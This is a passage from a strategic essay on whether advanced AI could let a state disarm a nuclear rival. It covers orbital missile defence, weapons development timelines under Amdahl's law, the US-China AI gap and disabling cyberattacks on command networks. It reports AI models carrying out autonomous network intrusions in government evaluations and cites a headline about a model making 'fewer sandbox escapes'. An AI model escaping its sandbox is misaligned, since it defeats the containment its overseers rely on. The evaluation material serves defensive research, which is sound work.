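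A tenfold cut is still possible. The American Physical Society says commercial companies have already lowered the cost of reaching low orbit by a factor of 20. But it knows of no Pentagon purchase of a whole system that achieved similar savings, and warns that cheap commercial hardware is often less reliable. Even a tenfold cut in CBO's price would leave a $2.2 million satellite, eleven times what Pimpale assumes.

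Pimpale's calculation also keeps the rival's missiles at today's price. In his longer essay, he expects Russia to use freely available AI models a few years behind the best. Those would presumably make its missiles somewhat cheaper too.

### Cheaper ways past the shield

The rival can build missiles that burn out sooner instead of matching the defender's satellites in number. Stein and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin, who argued in 1990 that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were 5 per cent heavier. By the formula above, cutting the burn from 190 to 100 seconds means the defender needs five times as many satellites, so a constellation that could stop 25 ordinary missiles would stop about five of these. An advisory panel to the Strategic Defense Initiative heard that a 60-second burn was possible and would reduce the payload by less than a fifth.

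AI could offset part of the fivefold increase by recognising launches faster. Cutting the interceptor's release time from 30 to 15 seconds would reduce the number of satellites needed against a 100-second missile by about a third, which is far too little to cancel the increase.

The rival could also launch cheap rockets without warheads to use up interceptors, or attack the satellites. A 1990 study at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also cited by Stein and colleagues, estimated that undefended interceptors would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons needed to destroy them. China and Russia have both tested anti-satellite weapons, though these probably cost much more than the ones in the study. The rival would only need to clear the sky above its launch site for a few minutes, but its anti-satellite weapons would also have to survive the first strike.

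Missiles that get past the satellites release their warheads, and the defender then needs interceptors on the ground. The United States has 44 of these, and they have hit their targets in about 55 per cent of tests, none of which was realistic. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the rival can surround each warhead with balloons as decoys. Lamb and Grego say nobody has solved how to tell the decoys from the warheads. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would nudge a balloon off course but hardly move a warhead. This takes much less power than destroying a missile, and AI might well help, but it remains a proposal.

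Moric calculated how decoys affect the cost of interceptors based on land and ships. If each missile carries five warheads and no decoys, and interceptors hit 90 per cent of the time, the defender spends 8 times as much as the attacker. If there are two decoys for every warhead and interceptors hit half the time, the defender spends 70 times as much. If the defender's costs fell tenfold, it would spend slightly less than the attacker in the first case but still 7 times as much in the second. AI could therefore make this kind of defence cheaper than attack only if it also solved the decoy problem.

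Some weapons avoid the shield. Russia says it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could reach a coastal city, and cruise missiles fly too low for interceptors in orbit. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon works, and expects a first strike to destroy most of the submarines and aircraft that would carry such weapons. He is right that these are minor threats just after a successful strike, but a rival that saw the shield being built would have a good reason to make more of these weapons.

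### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is already working on interceptors in orbit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against all missile attacks, including those by Russia and China, now called Golden Dome. CBO estimates that a system broadly like the one he described would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon says its programme will cost $185 billion over ten years, and has refused to brief CBO on its plans.

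Golden Dome's immediate aims are much narrower than those in the president's order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave priority in September to attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on American leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, connects existing defences, and the second, due in 2035, relies on new technology. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts of an orbital interceptor, but no whole system has been tested yet. Flight tests begin in 2027.

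Golden Dome's future depends on money. Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein told Congress the orbital interceptors "will not go into production" if the Pentagon can't afford them. Without them, CBO's total cost estimate falls to $448 billion. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that in November a Senate committee's draft bill cut the administration's $17 billion request. *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (Minadeo, 2026) reported the programme's deputy director as saying that work was continuing with the previous year's money.

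CBO says that even its $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. That may not reassure Moscow or Beijing, because a system far too small to stop a full salvo might still stop the missiles that survived an American first strike.

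## Testing the timetable: how fast AI could deliver new weapons

The second stage of Golden Dome is due in 2035, ten years after President Trump ordered the programme. If a weapon that could disarm Russia or China took that long to build, a rival a year or two behind in AI would have time to catch up or develop a countermeasure. An analyst therefore has to compare how long a weapon takes to develop with how long the lead in AI lasts.

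Suppose the leading state needs *T* years to field a weapon after its AI becomes good enough to design it. The rival has equally good AI *L* years later and then needs *C* years to field a countermeasure. The weapon is useful for

*L* + *C* − *T*

years. If the lead is one year, the weapon takes four years and the countermeasure takes two, the result is minus one, so the countermeasure is ready a year before the weapon. If AI cuts the weapon's development to two years, the leader has one year in which to use it. If the rival simply builds the same weapon, *C* equals *T*, and the leader's advantage lasts exactly as long as its lead in AI, however fast both sides work.

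The rival may do better than this, because as soon as it suspects something it can start on countermeasures that don't need advanced AI, such as mesh over roads. Pimpale therefore considers a secret programme, in which the leader might disguise weapons in orbit as a data centre. Secrecy delays the rival's response, but one good spy could expose the programme. An open build-up gives the rival much more warning, though the leader might win without a war if the rival decided resistance was hopeless.

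### How much of the work can AI speed up?

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to a weapons programme. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*).

The table applies Amdahl's law to a programme that would take 20 years without AI.

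| Share of the work that AI speeds up (*f*) | That share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 11 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 80 per cent | 5.6 years | 4.2 years | 4 years |
| 95 per cent | 2.9 years | 14 months | 12 months |

If half of the work keeps its old pace, even infinitely fast AI would need ten years. People who agree about how clever superintelligence would be can therefore disagree about when it would deliver a weapon, mostly because they disagree about *f*. With *s* at 100, AI would have to speed up 91 per cent of this programme to finish it in two years, and 98 per cent to finish it in seven months.

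The slow part includes experiments, materials, factories, testing, crew training and procurement. Some of these steps have a natural minimum length. For example, a sensor that must follow submarines all year needs trials in both winter and summer. But a government in a hurry can shorten the slow part by overlapping steps, whereas Amdahl's law treats its length as fixed. The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant for making bomb material before anyone knew which would work best, and it produced a bomb in about three years.

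### The case for very fast progress

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts a century of military advances in less than a decade, which would require progress to be more than ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to accelerate more than 90 per cent of the work to achieve this. He doesn't estimate this share, but he expects robots to automate physical labour too, so AI would also speed up factories and much of the testing.

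MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue in more detail for a similar pace in technology generally. They calculate that making a century's progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. The increase must be this large because good ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. On their conservative projection, AI would increase total research effort ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human researchers. That would be more than enough thinking, but it is unclear how much a shortage of laboratories and experiments would slow progress.

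They answer with a standard economic formula in which extra thinking can partly make up for missing equipment. They give thinking a weight of 70 per cent, roughly labour's share of American research spending. With 80 times as much thinking and no extra equipment, progress is then ten times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up 70 per cent of the work could never make the whole process more than about 3.3 times as fast. The results differ because only the first formula assumes that a clever enough designer can manage with fewer tests.

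MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could reuse old data, replace some physical experiments with simulations, and devote the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing the most informative experiments. Simulation can replace some tests, as it has for nuclear weapons. The United States has not exploded one since 1992, and relies largely on computer models and laboratory experiments to check that its warheads still work. However, those models draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and nobody has comparable data on disarming strikes.

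MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come mainly from mathematics, computing and other subjects that need few experiments, even if medicine stood still. This is reasonable for technology as a whole, but a weapon is ready only when its slowest essential part is ready. They accept that there could be fixed lags of a few years before more AI research produces new technology. They say this would only postpone the decade of rapid progress. But a state with a two-year lead could lose that lead during the delay, before it had a weapon.

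MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates for factories vary widely. In one example, an automated factory takes two years to copy itself, and three-quarters of all such factories are building more factories at any time. The total then doubles about every two and a half years and grows tenfold in about eight. Robots might multiply faster. A $100,000 robot that worked around the clock could do the work of five people and pay for itself in under six months. If the number of robots doubled every six months, it would grow tenfold in 20 months. Aschenbrenner's robot factories could be built within a two-year lead only at something like this faster rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

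### The case for delay

Fearon expects factories and armed forces to adopt an AI's ideas slowly. In the Perry World House volume, he suggests that the main military benefit of AGI may go to the country that uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient. He thinks this probably depends more on government and society than on AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing armed forces that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

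*Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, another chapter of the Perry World House volume, accepts that procurement rules and caution may slow armed forces down, but predicts that competition will make delay intolerable. This seems right about the rules, which a frightened government can suspend quickly. But the government can't speed up steel deliveries or crew training in the same way.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues list among what may be the strongest sceptical pieces, he argues that ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. For example, chess programs have improved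 at a roughly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially.

The chess example depends on how progress is measured, which weakens it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that progress in chess is steady on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given player. Thorstad's other two objections don't depend on the choice of scale. Even if Thorstad is right, AI could greatly speed up weapons research without improving itself explosively.

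Ord's own argument concerns what he calls generation time, the time AI needs to complete one round of improving AI. If the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, an endless number of rounds would fit into four years, and ability could rise without limit. But if every round took at least, say, a month, only six would fit, and ability would stay finite. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. Some rounds, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but improving the training process takes months and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. He expects progress to accelerate, settle at a fast but constant growth rate, and eventually level off.

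In July 2026 Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he didn't rule one out. He also warns in his paper that AI research running at ten times the human pace would be dangerous even without an explosion. At that speed, a rival seven months behind would be missing as much progress as humans make in nearly six years.

The time each round of testing takes also limits weapons development. If engineers need three months to build a prototype, test it and study the results, they can complete eight rounds in a two-year lead. Better AI can learn more from each round, and a rich state can test several prototypes at once, but neither advantage adds many rounds.

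AI researchers are divided on whether AI could speed up technology this much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave a 41 to 60 per cent chance that the argument was broadly correct. But the question was about technology in general, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how long it takes to build missiles.

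### What AI had sped up by late 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models, so the estimate is approximate.

If Claude had done its 26 per cent instantly and changed nothing else, the speed-up under Amdahl's law would be only 1.35 times. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate suggests that AI was also speeding up work that people still led. The growth in Claude's share since February matters more than its size, because a few more months of similar growth would leave little AI research for people to lead.

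The other evidence comes from ordinary software, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, this would happen if coding made up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. That figure is rough, since 180 per cent is the top of the range and releases vary in size.

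Neither result measures hardware, or how long a company needs to cast a rocket motor, qualify a new alloy or train a crew. The gap between more design work and more finished products is probably wider for weapons than for software, at least until robots do much more of the building, because a manufacturer has to build each missile, while a software company can copy its finished product almost for free.

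There is also little evidence about how AI affects science in general. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements, and they quote predictions of both faster and slower progress. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, again a tenfold speed-up. The researchers Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down, because scientists may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI gets good predictions out of it.

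### How long is the American lead?

Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. Test scores suggest an even smaller gap. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index 2026, puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023. But points don't convert neatly into months, and public tests leave out models that companies haven't released. Three months to a year is a reasonable estimate of the gap for released models, and the gap for unreleased ones could be larger.

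The United States has a much bigger advantage in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and project that it will stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI, which published their study, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

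China is also building other sites. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is building for at least 160,000 chips. But Huawei can't make enough good chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing out of each unit of memory. Together these differences imply that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chips also have less reliable software, and Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least a few years.

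American policy could shrink this advantage quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it an amount of AI computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times as much AI computing as its adversary would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and leave the question open. The formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse use gives a rough answer. If ten times the computing means ten times the AI researchers, discovery goes about 5.6 times as fast when research is pure thought, and about 3.3 times as fast when both countries have the same laboratories. A tenfold advantage in computing could therefore lengthen a lead of months, but by much less than tenfold.

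The two countries may also have different goals. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, the American lead in the most advanced AI could grow because China isn't racing. But Pimpale thinks China's stronger industry gives it the advantage if advanced AI takes longer to arrive.

### Theft and copying

A rival can shorten the lead by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Situational Awareness* warns that China could steal an AI able to do AI research and start its own intelligence explosion. If China then took fewer precautions, it might reach superintelligence first. A rival that stole only the algorithms would catch up more slowly, because it would still have to train a model. A rival can also use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's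 answers, to gain some of the stronger model's ability without stealing any files.

Theft reduces *L* in the formula at the start of this section, possibly to almost nothing. But stealing the model doesn't provide chips, so a thief with a tenth of the computing power would run fewer copies and do research more slowly. The United States would also keep its advantage from any weapons work it had already finished, unless China stole that too.

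Rivals can also learn a secret without stealing it, by discovering it themselves. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years until others published the idea. A rival's AI could likewise rediscover a new method of detecting submarines.

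The lead could also grow. Pimpale suspects that AI laboratories are close in capability largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and a government that treated AI as a national security matter could stop much of this. He also expects the country with the better AI to improve it faster. A forecaster should therefore not assume that today's seven-month lead will still hold in the mid-2030s, the period Pimpale writes about.

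### Two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. He doesn't say how large that lead must be. If it were today's seven months and didn't grow, the rival would match the leader's starting AI 17 to 53 months before the weapons were ready. That would be enough time to cover roads, disperse launchers and send more submarines to sea, but not to develop a new class of submarine.

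His estimate also requires AI to speed up 76 to 91 per cent of the work, if the 20-year programme is to shrink to between two and five years with *s* at 100. In the rocket companies' accounts that he uses to predict cheaper interceptors, research and administration make up only 49 to 69 per cent of spending. If they took the same share of the time, and AI sped up nothing else, the programme would last six to ten years. Spending is an imperfect guide to time, and robots could speed up production as well, but he doesn't rely on a breakthrough in robotics.

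Pimpale's estimate may also be too long for superintelligence. The AI in his scenario isn't necessarily superintelligent, and it helps human engineers instead of replacing them. A much better AI might find a simpler design that needs fewer tests and fewer new factories. But he applies Amdahl's law and accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

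A capability that depends on new satellites, underwater drones and interceptors could therefore be ready in two years, but five to ten years fits the evidence better. A country only months ahead would have to extend its lead to several years before such a programme could succeed against a rival that responded. An attack that relied almost entirely on software would avoid most of these delays, since AI can write, test and copy code without waiting for a factory.

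## Testing the opponent's reply: a disabling cyberattack

A disabling cyberattack is the proposed superweapon closest to what AI can do today, because AI can already do part of the work. Mitre asked, in the video RAND issued with his Senate testimony, what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. Such a workforce might produce his "splendid first cyber strike".

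Mitre's version would leave the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. A more ambitious version would also prevent nuclear retaliation. Both require the attacker to meet five conditions, and the victim can make each one harder to meet.

| The strike must | What the victim can do |
|---|---|
| Reach systems with no connection to public networks | Disconnect more systems and limit who can touch them |
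| Work the first time anyone uses it | Update software and replace equipment, even without knowing about the weakness |
| Work everywhere at once | Run several networks with different software |
| Last long enough | Repair the damage, or send orders another way |
| Convince the leader who has to order it | Keep the networks' design secret and plant false weaknesses |

To test the claim, an analyst should assume the victim makes every move its resources allow, using the AI it would probably have by then, and ask whether the cyberattack would still work.

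Even Mitre's version is hard to achieve against a victim that responds. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the ease of using proxies, outside groups that attack on a government's behalf, as a feature of cyber conflict. A strike that shut down every government network in China would not stop a proxy abroad that already had access to American systems.

### Why a hidden weakness is a poor basis for certainty

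A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw that the owner of the system doesn't know about or hasn't repaired. The attacker can't rehearse the full strike on the real network because a test might look like the start of a first strike, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. The attacker has to practise on a model instead, and the model is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded network. The attacker could keep a foothold in the real network to check that the flaw is still there, but that risks discovery.

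The victim may also remove the flaw by accident, in a routine update. Suppose the strike needs one flaw in each of ten systems, and each flaw has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing in any month. After one month there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten remain. After six months that chance falls to 5 per cent, and the attacker may not know that any flaw has gone.

AI could make the strike less likely to fail by finding spare flaws. If the attacker has three flaws in each system, the chance that every system still has at least one after six months is 83 per cent. But the victim can also use AI to search its own systems. If that search removes half of the flaws before the attack, the chance falls to 26 per cent, even without any routine repairs. The attacker would then need eight flaws in each system to raise it above 95 per cent. These figures assume that the flaws disappear independently,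 but the victim might replace a whole system and remove all of its flaws in a day.

Cyberattacks on isolated systems are difficult but possible. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. However, Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Weisiger wrote for Perry World House that even AGI would have no reliable way across an air gap, a physical separation between a system and other networks. A disarming strike would need a reliable way across because it would have to hit all its targets at the same moment, which Stuxnet did not have to do.

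Cyberattacks have mostly had limited, local effects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers can't confidently predict what their operations will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts. He argues that AI will greatly expand what cyberattacks can achieve, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. This is a good reason to expect bigger attacks, but a leader ordering a disabling strike needs above all to know what it will do, and having more experts only partly solves that problem.

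### What AI had done for attackers by December 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that tests of Mythos also found flaws in secret US government systems. Secrecy evidently had not kept those systems free of flaws, though outsiders might not have been able to reach them. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a newer version, Mythos 5.2, is even better at finding flaws.

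Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to do this on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run, while an older one failed every time.

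The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost less than $2 million, so Sulmeyer's shortage of experts is already easing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the advance a "major step change" in the title of a post on 1 December 2026.

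But AISI's network had only automatic protection, with no person or AI watching for intruders and responding. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, the software lacked the latest updates, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Above all, the models began with a connection to the network and had to take over only one target. The test is strong evidence that AI can find its own way through a network whose defences don't change. It provides no evidence about isolated systems, simultaneous attacks or defenders who respond.

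Attacks on real organisations have been less sophisticated. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future tools may be stealthier. A disabling strike would need stealth, because the attacker would have to prepare it in many places without being detected in any of them.

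Criminals don't need to be nearly so reliable. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that AI's unreliability favours attackers who can tolerate failures and unintended damage. A gang that fails at 99 companies and succeeds at the hundredth can still make money, but a government trying to prevent nuclear retaliation could lose a city if it fails once. Rising cybercrime is therefore much better evidence for a costly, disruptive cyberattack than for a disarming one.

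### What AI had done for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

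Repairs still lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic's Project Glasswing reports the flaws its models find to the people who maintain the software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings after seven months, of which only 217 were recorded as fixed. Maintainers don't record every repair, so the true number may be higher, but the gap is very large. If repairs lag similarly in military networks, the earlier assumption that a defender's search would remove half the flaws is too generous.

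Some findings also turn out not to be real flaws. The maintainers of curl, a common program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. An attacker's AI would produce false findings too, and the attacker couldn't ask the owner of a nuclear network to check them. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws reported by Anthropic that appear in the public catalogue, so finding many flaws doesn't lead directly to attacks.

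A mathematical proof can do more than a repair because it can rule out a whole type of flaw, including flaws nobody has found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing flaws it found. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

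However, each proof covers only the property someone chose to state. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error, for example, doesn't rule out an attack through a careless employee, a faulty chip or a badly configured network. A government would also have to extend such proofs to old military software or replace it, which would probably take years. Proofs are a strong reason to think AI may eventually favour defenders, but they offer little protection to a country attacked next year.

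For now, attackers probably have the advantage. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender who lets an AI change a live network risks breaking something that people depend on. The risk is especially serious in a nuclear command network, where a faulty repair could block a real order.

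### Nuclear command networks

A nuclear command network detects attacks, helps leaders decide what to do and carries their orders to the forces. The American network has more than 150 different systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that many parts are already vulnerable to attack. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, since AI offers little help against a command bunker 700 metres underground.

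He still expects an attacker to have great difficulty. Nuclear states run several networks on different frequencies and with different software, and some parts may not be digital at all, so a flaw in one network may not exist in the next. These are probably among the best-protected networks a state has, and their owners will use AI to defend them. Air gaps also make an attack harder, though no command network can be completely closed, because early-warning sensors have to send data to it.

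Cutting the links may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may tell the captain to retaliate. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership appeared to have been destroyed. An attacker who cut off Moscow's communications would have to be sure that the loss of contact would not help trigger such a system.

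A cyberattack would be most useful for delaying the victim's response, as Winter-Levy suggests. An hour-long outage would outlast a land-based missile's flight, so it could stop the victim from launching on warning. If it cut the victim's chance of firing in time from 30 to 5 per cent, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of a perfect strike would rise from 70 to 95 per cent. This is a large gain, but the attacker would still have to destroy the silos and find the mobile launchers and submarines. A submarine can wait for days and retaliate after the network is working again.

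A failed or discovered attempt could be worse than none. Winter-Levy warned that anything resembling an attack on nuclear command could start a dangerous escalation, and the victim can't easily tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing to strike. A worried government might also let lower-ranking officers launch without orders from the capital, which would make a disabling strike much less likely to succeed but an accidental launch more likely.

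### How long the window might last

Software gives the leading state its best chance of acting before a rival can respond. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead in AI and needs one month to prepare an attack, and the rival, once it has equally good AI, needs two months to find and repair the flaws. By the formula *L* + *C* − *T*, the attack would be usable for 7 + 2 − 1 = 8 months.

The eight months apply only if the rival does nothing until its AI catches up. Without any advanced AI, it can disconnect equipment, change its procedures and set up other ways of sending orders, and some of these steps take only days. It has also had plenty of warning. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, said AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months". The Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence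 official has expressed similar concerns.

The rival may also have similar AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made cyberattacks possible for people without special expertise, whereas a previous RAND study had found no clear benefit from earlier models. If novices can use these tools, so can a state with professional hackers. The leader's only exclusive advantage would be what its best unreleased models could do that widely available ones could not.

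Exercises can show how people might behave during such a window. In a RAND series, participants face an AI crisis and advise a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one exercise, Two Moonshots, participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. The exercise can't show whether the advantage would be real, but it suggests that a rival might act before anyone had a working weapon.

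A good exercise also has to let the opponent make its own moves. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, had members of Congress play the American side in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. Such an agent can expose a plan that works only if China doesn't respond. But its training includes only cyber operations that someone discovered, so the most successful ones may be missing.

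A leading state could plausibly gain a window of weeks or months in which it could seriously damage a rival's civilian and military networks. Disabling the rival's cyber forces completely would be much harder, because some could be abroad or offline. The case that a cyberattack alone could stop nuclear retaliation is weak, because the attacker would have to defeat several different networks on the first attempt and also stop commanders from acting on any orders they already hold.

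## Asking whether better weapons would decide a war

A state with a working cyberweapon, or even a reliable way to find submarines, would still have to use it to achieve something, such as defeating an army or winning a concession from a rival. People who expect AI to produce decisive weapons usually cite the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, as evidence that better weapons bring such gains.

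*Situational Awareness* cites the 1991 Gulf War as a case where better technology was decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops to dislodge such a force. By Aschenbrenner's account, the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers, yet its ground war took 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages were fairly conventional: guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons technology.

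The 100 hours followed about six weeks of bombing, and the coalition outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole. But the coalition still suffered far fewer casualties than experts had predicted. Even the best published forecast was three times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high. Whether the war supports Aschenbrenner depends on why the experts were so wrong.

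### Why the Iraqi army lost so badly

The defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that technology produced this result only because skilled troops used it against an enemy that made serious mistakes. He first ruled out bombing as the explanation, since about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived it and at least 600 of them fought back. The German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Better tanks can't explain the result either. Two US Marine divisions fought mainly in 1960s tanks without the new sights, and lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its modern ones. In training exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with the best equipment almost always lost to a very skilled American team playing an enemy with Soviet-type tanks.

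His main case is the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when three American cavalry troops met a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force, in a sandstorm. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire killed one American soldier and destroyed one American vehicle, and American fire probably destroyed a second.

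The Iraqis had made two basic errors. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which showed the Americans where the tanks were and barely slowed American shells. Their forward observers also sent no warning, so many crews were probably out of their tanks when the attack began.

Researchers had reconstructed the battle almost minute by minute, and Biddle used an Army computer simulation to fight it again with some conditions changed.

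| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost, out of about 68 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but still get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but stay behind sand piles | About 2 |
| Iraqis correct both errors | Almost 50 |
| Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights, and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
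| Americans arrive strung out instead of together | More than 25 |

Thermal sights, which detect heat, let the Americans see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis in the storm. But these sights can't detect a tank hidden below ground level, so its crew can wait until the attackers are close, when seeing further no longer helps.

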